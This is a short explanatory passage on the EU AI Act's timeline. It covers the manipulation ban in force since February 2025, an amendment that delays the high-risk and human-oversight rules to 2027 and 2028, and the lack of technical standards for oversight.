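The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, but the oversight rules don't apply yet. An amendment delayed them and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.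 One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one on quality management had appeared, so designers still had no official standard for human oversight.
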